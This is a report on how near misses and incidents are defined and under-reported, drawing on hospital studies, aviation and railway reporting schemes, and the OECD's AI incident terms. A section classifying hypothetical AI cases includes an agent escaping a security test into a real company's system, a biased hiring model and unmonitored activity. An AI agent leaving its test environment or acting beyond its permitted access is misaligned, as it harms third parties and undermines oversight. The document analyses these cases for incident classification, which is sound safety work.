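Whether an event reached anyone, whether it did harm and what stopped it are separate facts. Suppose an infusion pump detects an overdose and cuts out after the first few drops. The error reached the patient but did no harm, and a safeguard stopped it. If a porter happens to take a patient away for a scan just before a nurse starts the wrong drip, the error never reaches the patient, but only because of luck. The WHO defines a near miss by whether the event reached the patient, the Institute of Medicine by whether it did harm, and van der Schaaf by what stopped it, so people who use the same term may mean different things.

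Woodier asked 14 people from health care and 22 from other safety-critical industries to label four outcomes of a medication error. All 36 called it an incident when the patient was harmed. When the patient received the medicine but luckily did not react, nine of the health care participants called it an incident and five a near miss. When a nurse stopped the medicine, ten of them called it a near miss. The health care participants disagreed most when the prescribing system blocked the order. Seven called that a near miss, six a non-event and one an incident, with a kappa of only 0.09. In the other industries, 21 of the 22 participants called the blocked order a non-event because the system had worked as designed.

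From these interviews and two literature reviews, Woodier derived six features of a near miss:

- It depends on its context, so an event may qualify in one industry and not in another.
- It involves at least one interruption in a developing sequence of events.
- The context also determines which interruptions count, and how many there must be.
- An interruption by a person or by luck makes the near miss significant, because neither is reliable.
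- It reveals a vulnerability, and people should not treat it as proof that the system is safe.
- In health care, the interruption comes before the event reaches the patient.

Under Woodier's proposed definition, a patient safety near miss occurs when luck or someone involved in the patient's care interrupts events that could otherwise have reached and harmed the patient. This excludes automatic blocks. It also excludes a lucky escape after the patient has swallowed the wrong pill, because the error has already reached the patient.

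This differs from the Eindhoven model in how it treats routine human checks. For van der Schaaf, a compulsory double-check is an official defence, so an error it catches is not a near miss. Woodier counts the same catch as a near miss because a check that relies on a person will sometimes fail. That seems right for finding weak points, though it would make near misses very common in any hospital that double-checks its medicines.

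The new definition is unlikely to end the argument. *Updating Eindhoven* (Woodier, Burnett and Sampson, 2024) again reports no clear agreement among health care professionals, regulators and people from other industries. AHRQ's online summary of the paper describes near misses as events that could have harmed a patient but did not, although AHRQ's own reporting forms use the narrower meaning.

The nuclear industry judges more finely how near a miss was. Its plants rely on "defence in depth", a series of independent barriers. Woodier describes a view that a near miss occurs when several barriers have failed and few remain, or when those that remain depend on people. The number of degraded barriers also helps the industry decide which events to investigate. By this measure, an event stopped by the last of five barriers came closer to causing harm than one stopped by the first, even though neither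 reached anyone.

### The OECD's terms for AI

The OECD avoids most of these difficulties by using harm as its only dividing line. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an *AI incident* as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four kinds of harm:

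- injury or harm to the health of a person or group, including their mental health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

A *serious AI incident* involves a death or a serious form of one of these harms. A disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. An *AI disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. An *AI hazard* is an event, circumstance or series of events that "could plausibly lead" to an AI incident. A *serious AI hazard* could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

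Perset and Aranda explicitly classify near misses as hazards, describing them as events that could have led to an incident. The classification needed to be explicit because the hazard wording, "could plausibly lead", refers to the future, and an event that somebody has already stopped can no longer lead to an incident.

The scheme avoids the WHO's contradiction because a circumstance can be either an incident or a hazard, depending on whether harm occurred. An annex somewhat weakens this distinction by using "harm" to cover both potential and actual harm. But the hazard category combines three very different things: a badly designed system that has not yet failed (a reportable circumstance in the WHO's terms), a failure that somebody caught (a near miss) and a failure that reached a person without hurting them (a no-harm incident).

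The OECD's definition of harm is also much wider than a hospital's. It includes damage to a person's reputation, financial loss and breaches of copyright, some of which can occur before anybody uses the system. Other AI definitions combine harm and near misses under one name. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event", so the same event can count as an incident under that definition but only as a hazard under the OECD's.

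### What it means for an AI failure to reach someone

In a hospital, it is usually obvious that the error has to reach a patient. An AI system may have no patient, and its failures can affect applicants, bystanders or the owners of other computers. A workable definition for AI is that a failure reaches someone when the system's output or action gets past the last control of the organisation running it and reaches a person, a decision about a person, or someone else's system.

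A rule therefore has to specify whom it protects. Woodier notes that industries treat some events as near misses even though somebody was affected, such as a member of an aircraft's crew becoming incapacitated in flight or members of the public receiving radiation above the legal limit. The first is a near miss only if the rule is meant to protect the aircraft and its passengers, and not the crew. An AI rule must likewise specify whether it protects the developer, because an agent, a model that can take actions by itself, may damage its own developer's computers. Under the translation above, that damage has not reached anyone, which would be a poor result for a rule concerned with loss of control.

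One event can also reach some people and not others. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) uses the 2016 theft from Bangladesh Bank as an example of a near miss. A Deutsche Bank employee queried a payment instruction that misspelled "foundation", which prevented further losses of around $850 million or more, but the thieves had already taken some money. It seems best to classify such an event by the furthest point it reached and to record separately what was prevented. If a faulty model update reaches a twentieth of users before engineers withdraw it, the whole event would count as an incident, even though most users were unaffected.

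Five cases show how the definitions work in practice:

- **Blocked answer.** A chatbot generates instructions that could injure the user, and an automatic filter stops them before they appear.
- **Ignored answer.** The same instructions appear on the screen, but the user does not follow them.
- **Escaped test agent.** During a security test, an agent enters a real company's system and leaves without damaging anything.
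- **Monitoring gap.** Engineers find that their monitoring misses one kind of activity, and they fix it before anybody exploits it.
- **Unnoticed bias.** A hiring model gives an applicant a lower score because of her ethnic group. She does not get an interview, and neither she nor the employer notices the bias.

| Case | WHO and AHRQ | Institute of Medicine | Eindhoven model | Woodier | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
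| Blocked answer | Near miss | Near miss | Return to normal | Not a near miss | Hazard |
| Ignored answer | No-harm incident | Near miss | Near miss if the user recognised the danger, otherwise an incident | Incident | Hazard |
| Escaped test agent | No-harm incident, unless the entry itself was harmful | Near miss, with the same exception | Near miss if somebody intervened, otherwise an incident | Incident | Hazard, or an incident if the entry violated protected rights |
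| Monitoring gap | Reportable circumstance (AHRQ: unsafe condition) | Near miss, if leaving the gap was an omission | Not a near miss | Not a near miss | Hazard |
| Unnoticed bias | Harmful or no-harm incident | Harmful event or near miss | Incident | Incident | Incident, if it broke discrimination law |

Some of these entries are debatable, but the Institute of Medicine's definition can count all five cases as near misses. The OECD's classifies the first four as hazards, with some doubt about the agent. Neither definition would help an analyst find failures that got past every control, because both group them with failures that the controls stopped.

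The Eindhoven model makes finer distinctions, but applying them often requires facts that nobody has. The ignored answer is a near miss if the user saw that it was dangerous and an incident if the user got bored and closed the window. A developer's logs will rarely show which happened. Van Steen and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing "human passive" near misses, in which a person does not take the step that an attack depended on. That category would include the ignored answer whatever the user was thinking, but it removes the distinction between good judgement and luck.

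Harm is uncertain in the two cases where it matters most. Whether the agent did harm depends on the definition. Cybersecurity specialists count a breach of confidentiality as harm, so an agent that only read customer records may still have done some. With the biased score, nobody knows whether a fair one would have earned the applicant an interview. The WHO's definition of a no-harm incident requires that no "discernible" harm resulted, so an organisation that never looks for bias could put every such case in that category. But both failures clearly reached somebody, because the agent was inside another company's system and the employer had the score when it made its decision.

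Reach therefore sorts the cases most consistently. It depends on where an output or action went, which investigators can often trace in system logs. They don't have to reconstruct what a user was thinking or how an applicant's career would otherwise have gone. Reach separates the blocked answer from the ignored one, and the monitoring gap falls outside both groups because no failure was in progress. The main exception is harm that arises during development. Perset and Aranda note that training a model on proprietary information could infringe copyright, which would harm the material's author even though no output had left the company. A rule based on reach should still count such events as harmful incidents.

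If reach were the only test, every blocked answer would count as a near miss. Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI providers use automatic classifiers to screen their models' inputs and outputs, and how large numbers of alerts burden the people who must check them. A count of blocked answers might reflect what users ask for more than how safe the system is. A useful second test is what stopped the event. A provider could leave out blocks by an automatic control that worked as intended, and keep the cases in which a person happened to notice, luck stopped the event, or only one control remained.

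Some branches of medicine have defined near misses concretely enough for a computer to recognise them. Woodier cites research that counted a near miss whenever a clinician ordered a medicine and withdrew the order within ten minutes. Britain's transfusion reporting scheme, Serious Hazards of Transfusion, counts errors that could have led to a wrong blood group or the wrong blood component as near misses if somebody recognised them before the transfusion. An equivalent for AI agents might be any attempt to connect to an address outside the test environment that failed only because the address did not exist. Engineers could search their logs for such attempts without first agreeing on what a near miss is.

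## How much harm do hospital reporting systems miss, and why?

Even a reporting system with well-defined terms depends on people filing reports, and the reports alone don't show how many are missing. Researchers estimate the capture rate, the share of events that a system recorded, by counting the events another way and checking which ones have a matching report. In hospitals, they have usually found that most harm went unreported.

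### Counting harm without relying on reports

Most studies use record review, in which clinicians read a sample of patients' notes and look for harm that resulted from care. Reading full records is slow, so reviewers often use a trigger tool, a list of clues, such as an order for an antidote, that show where to look. In direct observation, a researcher watches staff and can catch errors that nobody wrote down. Software can also search electronic records for signs of harm in near real time. The Betsy Lehman Center (2025), a patient safety agency in Massachusetts, describes a possible pilot of this approach in the state's hospitals.

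The best national figures come from *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). HHS OIG took a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. Physicians reviewed a case if the billing data contained a diagnosis that the patient did not have on admission, if nurses using a trigger tool found signs of harm, or if the patient was back in hospital within 30 days. They read 420 cases and found 302 harm events, 128 serious and 174 temporary. HHS OIG then described each event to the hospital and asked whether any incident reporting system there had recorded it. Hospitals answered for 293 events and had recorded 40, or 14%. The true figure may be somewhat higher,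 because two years had passed and some hospitals may have withheld reports for fear of liability.

Studies with other designs have found that reporting systems capture an even smaller share of harm. *The Incident Reporting System Does Not Detect Adverse Drug Events* (Cullen, Bates and colleagues, 1995) identified 54 cases of patients harmed by drugs in one hospital, only 3 of which had incident reports. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of detecting adverse events, using 795 patient records from three hospitals. Of 393 adverse events, the trigger tool found 354, automated indicators based on billing codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found 4.

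Westbrook, Li and colleagues (*What Are Incident Reports Telling Us?*, 2015) audited 3,291 patient records at two Sydney hospitals and found 12,567 prescribing errors, of which about one in 800 had an incident report. Many of the errors were trivial, but 539 could plausibly have harmed the patient. Staff noticed about 118 of those 539 and reported seven. Most of the 539 therefore went unreported because staff didn't notice them, though staff also failed to report nearly all the ones they did notice. The researchers also watched nurses give 7,451 doses of medicine and saw errors in 2,043 of them. None of these errors had an incident report.

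These percentages are not comparable, because a study that counts every prescribing slip will find a lower capture rate than one that counts only injuries. HHS OIG's figures also depend on what it counts, which is harm from medical care whether or not anybody made a mistake. In its later sample, the reviewers thought that better care could have prevented 43% of events. A hospital that used the WHO's definition of an incident, which requires "unnecessary harm", could argue that some of the others were not incidents.

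That argument is weaker because hospitals missed serious events as well as minor ones. In the 2012 study, staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that led to permanent disability or death, and the capture rates for serious and temporary harm did not differ significantly.

Record review also misses events, because reviewers can find only what somebody wrote down. A near miss that a nurse corrects in a few seconds usually goes unrecorded, so none of HHS OIG's percentages apply to near misses. Reports also contain information that reviewers do not find in records. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, a Dutch comparison of records with incident reports, complaints and legal claims, found little overlap between the adverse events that professionals and patients reported. Many of their reports did not concern an adverse event, but could still contain useful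 information about the quality of care.

### From the bedside to the regulator

HHS OIG repeated its study with 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), reviewers found 299 harm events. Hospitals gave information on 266 of them, of which they had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that HHS OIG could not determine what had happened with the remaining 16%. The capture rate for the 266 events was therefore between 35% and 51%, depending on how many of the unclear cases hospitals had captured.

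Hospitals had to report some of the captured events to outside bodies. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, requires hospitals to report certain infections and can reduce payments to those that do not routinely do so. In October 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia also had mandatory reporting systems, most of which covered a narrow set of serious events. The table follows the events in both studies through each stage.

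| Stage | Patients from October 2008 | Patients from October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the sample | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events that reviewers found | 302 | 299 |
| Events for which hospitals answered | 293 | 266 |
| Events that hospitals had captured | 40 | 94 |
| Captured events that hospitals had to report externally | 4 (states only) | 15 (CMS or states) |
| Events they reported as required | 3 | 5 |

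CMS's rules covered nine of the 15 events in the later study and state rules covered eight, including two covered by both. Hospitals reported four of the nine to CMS's system. They reported one of the eight to a state, a case in which a blood clot medicine caused bleeding and permanent brain injury. The seven events they did not report to states included two that contributed to patients' deaths and two that caused permanent harm. One of the patients who died had waited five days for surgery to treat dying intestinal tissue, and the hospital's staff could not tell HHS OIG whether they had reported the case. HHS OIG counted answers of "don't know" as failures to report, so hospitals may have reported a few of these events. Hospitals also voluntarily reported seven of the 79 captured events that they had no duty to report, not counting any confidential reports to patient safety organisations.

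The rise in capture from 14% to at least 35% suggests that hospitals improved, but some of it may come from methods that do not need anyone to file a report. The earlier study asked about incident reporting systems, although it accepted documents such as infection logs as evidence. The later one also counted "other surveillance systems", and Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals most often flagged the captured events through reviews of medical records (54%) or real-time patient monitoring (40%). Catching more events this way would still be good for patients, but the rise is weak evidence that staff had become more willing to report.

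The figures for state reporting are even easier to misread because the two studies count different events. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* (2012) found that states required reports of 35 of the 293 events and received three. Hospitals had no internal record of 31 of the 32 events they failed to report, so HHS OIG concluded that the main problem was noticing events rather than reporting them. The 2025 study considered only events that hospitals had already captured. Counted that way, hospitals reported three of four reportable events to states in the earlier study and one of eight in the later one. These numbers are too small to show a decline, but they suggest that a hospital can get better at finding harm without getting better at reporting it to the regulator.

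Pennsylvania stands out in the earlier data because it required hospitals to report harm events of any severity. It had 21 of the 35 reportable events, and its hospitals reported three of them (an allergic reaction, a fall and a pressure ulcer). Hospitals in other states reported none of their 14 reportable events, six of which had contributed to a death. Limiting a rule to serious events therefore does not ensure that hospitals report them.

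Even when hospitals captured an event, they often made no changes in response. In the 2025 study, HHS OIG had enough information to assess the follow-up to 48 captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of them, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements such as staff training or closer monitoring. In the 2012 study, hospitals had investigated 28 of the 40 captured events but changed a policy after only five.

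### Harm that staff do not recognise

HHS OIG's evidence suggests that missing reports have more to do with staff failing to recognise harm than with staff hiding their mistakes. In the 2012 study, hospital administrators explained why each event had gone unreported. For 62% of all events, they thought staff had not seen the event as reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff normally reported but had not reported this time. Reporting all of this second group would have raised the capture rate from 14% to only 38%.

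Staff most often failed to see an event as reportable because there was no perceptible error or because the harm was an expected side effect, with each reason accounting for 12% of all events. They had reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events related to catheters, such as infections. A fall is easier to recognise as an incident because it happens at a particular moment, while an infection develops over days and looks like illness. Administrators worried that this reporting pattern could draw safety work towards falls and away from slower harms such as blood clots.

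The later study found much the same. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* reports that staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm and could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying disease. A further 4% became apparent only after the patient had gone home. Hospitals conceded that their systems should have captured 8%. The hospitals gave these explanations about five years after the events, and an administrator may find it easier to write that staff misunderstood the definition than that they were afraid. Fear could therefore play a larger part than these figures indicate.

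Some hospitals had decided in advance not to capture certain harm, which TechTarget gives as the reason for 16% of missed events. Several required reports only of harm that led to serious injury or death, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Since hospitals set their own definitions, the same injury could count at one hospital and not at another. In 2012, HHS OIG recommended that AHRQ and CMS create a list of potentially reportable events, because none of the 34 hospitals where it interviewed administrators kept a list of events that staff had to report. In 2025, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* made a broader recommendation, that the two agencies align definitions of harm and create a shared taxonomy. Both agreed, but HHS OIG still lists the recommendation as unimplemented.

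A hospital may also recognise the harm but misapply an outside body's reporting criteria. One hospital in the 2025 study did not report an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, because staff thought the patient already had it on admission. HHS OIG's physicians found that it had developed more than three days after admission. It is hard to tell whether such mistakes are honest, because they allow the hospital to avoid filing a report. HHS OIG had earlier raised concerns about hospitals departing from the federal definitions of reportable infections.

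### Fix and forget

When staff notice an event but don't report it, a common reason is that they have already solved the problem. Hewitt and Chreim (2015), in *Fix and forget or fix and report*, interviewed 40 people in the general medicine department of a teaching hospital in Ontario, including nurses, doctors, pharmacists and clerks. The hospital's written definition of a reportable event was broad, covering any circumstance in which medical care harmed or could have harmed a patient. But when staff could deal with a problem themselves, most of them fixed it without reporting it.

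Near misses were one example. A nurse described picking up the wrong bag of intravenous fluid during a hectic shift, noticing, and putting it back. She had been told that this was a near miss and should be reported, but said that "we would drown in paperwork if we did that". Her objection is reasonable, though it depends on whether near misses are worth reporting.

Staff also treated problems as one-off events in the care of a particular patient. If a doctor's order was illegible, a nurse phoned the doctor, got the right dose and considered the matter closed. Another patient received short-acting insulin instead of the long-acting kind. The patient's blood sugar was fine when the team checked it, so a resident doctor concluded that there was nothing to report. This was a no-harm incident rather than a near miss, because the wrong drug had reached the patient. The resident judged the error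 by its outcome, but someone investigating how the two insulins got mixed up would still have wanted to know about it.

Other failures happened so often that staff stopped seeing them as failures. The radiology department regularly lost requests for scans, which delayed assessment and treatment. Staff got used to delivering the forms by hand, and nobody reported the losses. An educator described nurses who opened five or six dry alcohol swabs to find a wet one and then carried on, until somebody eventually asked why all the swabs were dry. Because frequency can make a hazard seem normal, staff may not report the most common hazards first.

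Hewitt and Chreim studied one department, and key staff recommended many of the interviewees, so their results cannot show how often people fix and forget. The interviews do show why a broad definition may achieve little by itself, because the hospital's definition covered nearly all of these events, but a report would not have helped the patient in front of the nurse. Hewitt and Chreim also cite research in which nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift coping with failures the hospital could have removed, so the quick fix may take more time in the long run.

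### Fear, time and feedback

A recent survey gives a better idea of what discourages people from reporting near misses they recognise. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 2,200 operating-room nurses at a large two-campus hospital in China. Of these nurses, 1,551 had seen at least one near miss in the previous 12 months, most often a discrepancy in the count of instruments, sponges or needles. Only 478 of those 1,551 (30.8%) had formally reported any.

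That figure is a share of nurses, not of near misses, so a nurse who saw eight near misses and reported one counts as a reporter. The share of near misses that nurses reported was probably lower, since 79% of the nurses who had seen a near miss had seen more than one, while 41% of those who had reported any had filed only one report. The survey defined near misses broadly and, like the Institute of Medicine, included events that reached the patient without doing harm.

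When asked what stopped them from reporting, 63% of all the nurses agreed that they feared blame, 57% said they lacked time and 56% feared damage to their working relationships. Only 36% found reporting easy, and 23% agreed that they received feedback afterwards, the lowest agreement with any statement in the survey. Yet 65% believed that reporting near misses prevents future harm, so for many nurses the obstacle was the time and personal risk involved in reporting rather than doubt about its purpose.

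Li and colleagues then tested which of these attitudes were associated with reporting. Nurses who rated the reporting system one standard deviation higher had about 2.2 times the odds of having reported, while those who perceived greater barriers had lower odds. After the researchers accounted for these two factors, neither comfort with speaking up nor time pressure was clearly associated with reporting. The survey cannot show whether the higher ratings or the reporting came first, since nurses may think better of a system after it has responded to their reports. But the association between ratings and reporting remained when the researchers removed the question about feedback, so making reports easier to file seems promising.

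Interviews with Korean nurses in *Understanding nurses’ experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* show how these pressures combine. One nurse did not know whether to tell her immediate boss or someone more senior. Another stopped reporting because nobody told him what came of his earlier reports, and he felt he was making a fuss about nothing. A third feared losing a promotion and the respect of junior colleagues. One nurse admitted that early in her career she had forgotten to take a patient's blood pressure and made up a reading, and she asked the interviewer whether that was a near miss.

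Under-reporting is not inevitable, however. *Registration of catheter-related complications in adverse events reporting systems* found that six Dutch hospitals registered even fewer of these complications than the 25% the researchers had expected. It contrasts this with Dutch surgery, where registering complications is part of daily work and the national system captures 85% of serious adverse events. The gap suggests that people report more when they don't have to stop their normal work and open a separate system, though other differences between surgeons and other staff might also contribute.

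### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

When most events go unreported, a small change in reporting habits can have a large effect on the total. The number of reports depends on three things: exposure, how often harm occurs for a given amount of exposure, and the capture rate. Suppose a hospital receives 50 reports of harmful medication incidents one year and 100 the next. Any of the following could have happened:

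| Scenario | Doses given | Harmful incidents per 1,000 doses | Harmful incidents | Capture rate | Reports | Reports per 1,000 doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100,000 | 5 | 500 | 10% | 50 | 0.5 |
| Second year: more dangerous care | 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 1 |
| Second year: more use | 200,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 0.5 |
| Second year: better reporting | 100,000 | 5 | 500 | 20% | 100 | 1 |
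| Second year: safer care and much better reporting | 100,000 | 2.5 | 250 | 40% | 100 | 1 |

In the last row, the hospital has halved the harm it does, but its reports have doubled. A manager who saw only the report totals might punish the ward even though it had become safer, and staff would learn to report less.

Dividing reports by doses helps to identify the hospital that treated more people. The other three scenarios still look the same, because the number of reports per dose depends on both how dangerous the care is and how willing people are to report problems. Ten of the 34 administrators whom HHS OIG interviewed for its 2012 study said they sometimes found their own data hard to interpret, for example when a rise could mean either more events or better reporting. The same problem affects comparisons between hospitals, and Westbrook and colleagues concluded that the frequency of incident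 reports is not an accurate way to compare their risk.

Reports can rise because reporting has improved. *The effect of clinical pharmacists’ intervention in adverse drug reaction reporting*, which covers nine years of data, found that reports increased significantly after pharmacists became involved in reporting. The study attributes the increase to fewer reactions going unreported, not to more dangerous drugs.

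As'ad (2026), in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care*, proposes ways to make near-miss figures more informative. Hospitals would calculate near-miss rates using a denominator suited to each activity, such as 1,000 patient-days on a ward or 10,000 doses in a pharmacy. They would plot the rates on control charts, which show whether a change is larger than random variation would explain, and would weight each near miss by its potential severity. However, a control chart cannot show whether such a change came from the care or from the reporting, and a severity-weighted total also rises when people report more. As'ad therefore recommends reading the figures alongside rates of actual harm and surveys of safety culture.

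A more direct test is to repeat the independent count. In the example, reviewers who examined a random sample of records each year could tell a hospital with 250 harmful incidents from one with 1,000. They could also estimate the capture rate by comparing their findings with the reports. This costs far more than counting reports, but reviewers don't need to examine every record.

For AI, exposure can change much faster than in a hospital. If the use of a chatbot doubles within months, reports could double even if it fails at the same rate, and publicity about one failure may prompt people to report others. The nearest equivalent of record review would be for independent reviewers to look for incidents in a random sample of a company's logs, then check which ones the company had reported. They would face some of the same limits as the physicians who read hospital notes, since logs rarely show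 what a user did with an answer.

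## Are near misses worth reporting?

Reporting more of the near misses that hospital staff see would take up their time and analysts' time, so the reports need to be useful enough to justify it. The usual argument for collecting them rests on four premises: near misses happen far more often than harm, they have the same causes as harm, people will describe them more freely, and organisations that analyse them make changes that prevent harm.

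Barach and Small (2000), in *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, made this argument to doctors after reviewing 25 reporting systems in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. The first premise is well supported, but the evidence for the others is weaker than confident statements of the argument suggest.

### How common near misses are

Barach and Small estimate that near misses occur between 3 and 300 times as often as adverse events. The range is wide partly because the underlying studies covered different populations and counted events differently. Their figure includes errors that reached a patient but caused no harm, because they define "near miss" as broadly as the Institute of Medicine does. Even at the low end of the range, a hospital would have three times as many near misses as adverse events to learn from.

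Near misses are especially useful where accidents are too rare to study. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes one month of surveillance data from four American airports. No two aircraft collided on a taxiway that month, but the equipment recorded 40 occasions, among about 483,000 interactions between aircraft, when two were within three seconds of a possible collision.

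However, those 40 events are hard to interpret. The rate was about 30 per 100,000 interactions at Memphis and about 5 at John F. Kennedy in New York. An airport with a higher rate might be more dangerous, or its staff might be better at moving aircraft safely when they are close together. Instruments detected these events, whereas hospitals mostly depend on staff to report near misses.

### What makes people report

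Barach and Small expect fewer obstacles to reporting near misses because an event without a victim creates little legal liability. But hospital staff still seem to face obstacles, since most of the nurses in Li and colleagues' survey said fear of blame discouraged them from reporting. Overcoming that fear can take a lot of protection, as the US Aviation Safety Reporting System shows.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how people who file reports are protected. Each report has a strip that identifies the person who filed it. After asking any questions, NASA's staff stamp the strip with the time and return it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports, and a federal regulation forbids the agency to use them in enforcement. NASA also bars the system's analysts from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

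The receipt gives the reporter some protection if the FAA hears about the event from someone else. The FAA can still investigate and find that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
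- the person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

A pilot who strays into restricted airspace by mistake therefore has a good reason to report it, even if nobody seems to have noticed. The same pilot gets no protection after a crash, and NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with names attached. This partly supports Barach and Small's view, because a regulator can more easily forgive an event that hurt nobody. But the pilot reports because the FAA has promised leniency, and the lack of harm alone would not be enough.

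People use the system heavily. It received an average of about 400 reports a month at the start and 106,087 in all of 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The system's newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*, now puts the figure at more than 10,000 a month. However, the waiver can distort the count. Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, advises against immunity from discipline because everyone involved in an event, and even bystanders, may report it to gain protection.

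Wright's data allow a rare comparison between protected and unprotected reports. When a British train driver passed a red signal without permission, a manager investigated, and a driver who passed three lost the right to drive. Drivers tended to say as little as possible in these investigations. Some blamed the brakes or the rails, while others admitted to a brief lapse in concentration, hoping nobody would look into their driving skills. Of 116 investigations, 26 (22%) contained too little information for Wright to identify the causes. Drivers could also report voluntarily to a confidential scheme called CIRAS, where only 7 of the 194 incidents they described (4%) lacked enough information.

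Wright's interviews with the drivers who used CIRAS probably explain some of the difference, because they would have filled gaps in the drivers' accounts. But drivers were still guarded about the red-signal events, even though most of those had also done no damage. People seem to speak freely about an event when they trust the recipient of the report, whether or not anyone was hurt.

That trust can weaken, and Barach and Small mention notable drops in aviation reporting when relations between the parties worsened. More recently, The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) described a fall in US military air transport's voluntary reports from 688 in fiscal year 2024 to a projected 543 in 2025. As with hospital reports, the totals alone don't show why the number changed.

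### Heinrich's triangle

The *common cause hypothesis* is the claim that near misses and harmful incidents have the same causes. Most of the argument for reporting near misses depends on it, because without shared causes a hospital could prevent thousands of near misses and still injure as many patients as before. Barach and Small make a strong version of the claim, writing that the same patterns of causes precede both kinds of event and that only recovery determines the outcome. The hypothesis is still a standard assumption in hospital research. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, which tests a way to improve incident reporting, treats it as one of the foundations of reporting.

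Wright traces the hypothesis to H. W. Heinrich, an insurance industry employee who published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. Heinrich estimated that out of 330 similar accidents involving the same person, 300 would cause no injury, 29 would cause a minor injury and one would cause a disabling injury. Safety managers usually draw these figures as a triangle with the disabling injury at the top. Later researchers drew triangles with different ratios. Bird analysed 1,753,498 accident reports from 297 companies and found that for every serious injury there were 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents without visible damage. A West German triangle shows an estimated 70,000 near accidents for every fatal one.

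Wright points out that removing events from the bottom of the triangle will reduce the number at the top only if the ratio between the levels is stable. The ratio may only describe what happened in one set of workplaces over one period. Railway maintenance workers, for example, tend to have either near misses or fatal accidents, with little in between, so their triangle has an unusual shape.

Wright also cites oil industry figures that show only a loose connection between the levels. Deaths had a correlation of 0.66 with injuries that caused lost work time and 0.47 with injuries that only restricted a person's duties, where 1 would mean that the two counts rise and fall exactly together. Companies defined these injuries differently, which may have weakened the correlations. Even so, a safety manager who used minor injury counts to predict deaths would often be wrong.

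Heinrich also classified some 50,000 accidents by cause and found that those with major, minor and no injuries had similar causes. But he gave each accident only one cause, apparently did all the classification himself, and did not test whether others would classify the accidents the same way. Later editions of his book left this analysis out, and the 1980 edition, by Heinrich, Petersen and Roos, rejected altogether the idea that severe and minor accidents have similar causes. They noted that handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary total disabilities but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity accounted for 13% of the deaths and permanent total disabilities but hardly any of the less serious injuries.

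Wright replies that the 1980 edition confuses how often accidents happen with why they happen. This seems logically right, since lifting and electricity are types of accident rather than causes, and a badly planned job could lead to either a strained back or an electrocution. But the figures are still a warning for someone deciding what to fix, because a company that dealt with its most frequent injuries first would spend years on lifting before it looked at the wiring.

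Dekker and Pitzer (2015) describe a similar problem in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*. Large fatal accidents still sometimes surprise industries whose figures for minor incidents and injuries have levelled off.

### The railway test

Wright thought that earlier studies had not tested the hypothesis properly, because many of them compared numbers of events rather than causes. To test it more directly, Wright collected incidents involving drivers at one British railway company and sorted them by outcome. Wright published the test in 2004 with van der Schaaf, who developed the Eindhoven model.

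The 240 incidents came from three sources. The company's formal inquiries, usually run by four or five senior managers and a union representative, covered the most serious events. The other sources were managers' investigations of red-signal events and drivers' confidential reports to CIRAS.

| Source | Death or injury | Damage only | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal inquiries | 17 | 18 | 11 |
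| Red-signal investigations | 0 | 7 | 81 |
| CIRAS reports | 0 | 0 | 106 |
| Total | 17 | 25 | 198 |

Wright used a list of 21 causal factors, such as fatigue, maintenance and training, and assigned 750 causes to the 240 incidents. Wright then calculated each factor's share of the causes at each level of severity and tested whether the shares differed between levels by more than chance would explain.

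They differed significantly for only three factors, all more common in the incidents that killed or injured someone. Procedures made up 16.6% of the causes in those incidents and 6.9% in near misses. Training made up 7.7% and 0.7% respectively. Knowledge-based errors, in which someone works out the wrong answer to an unfamiliar problem, made up 10.2% and 2.3%. Wright concluded that the results gave the hypothesis "qualified support".

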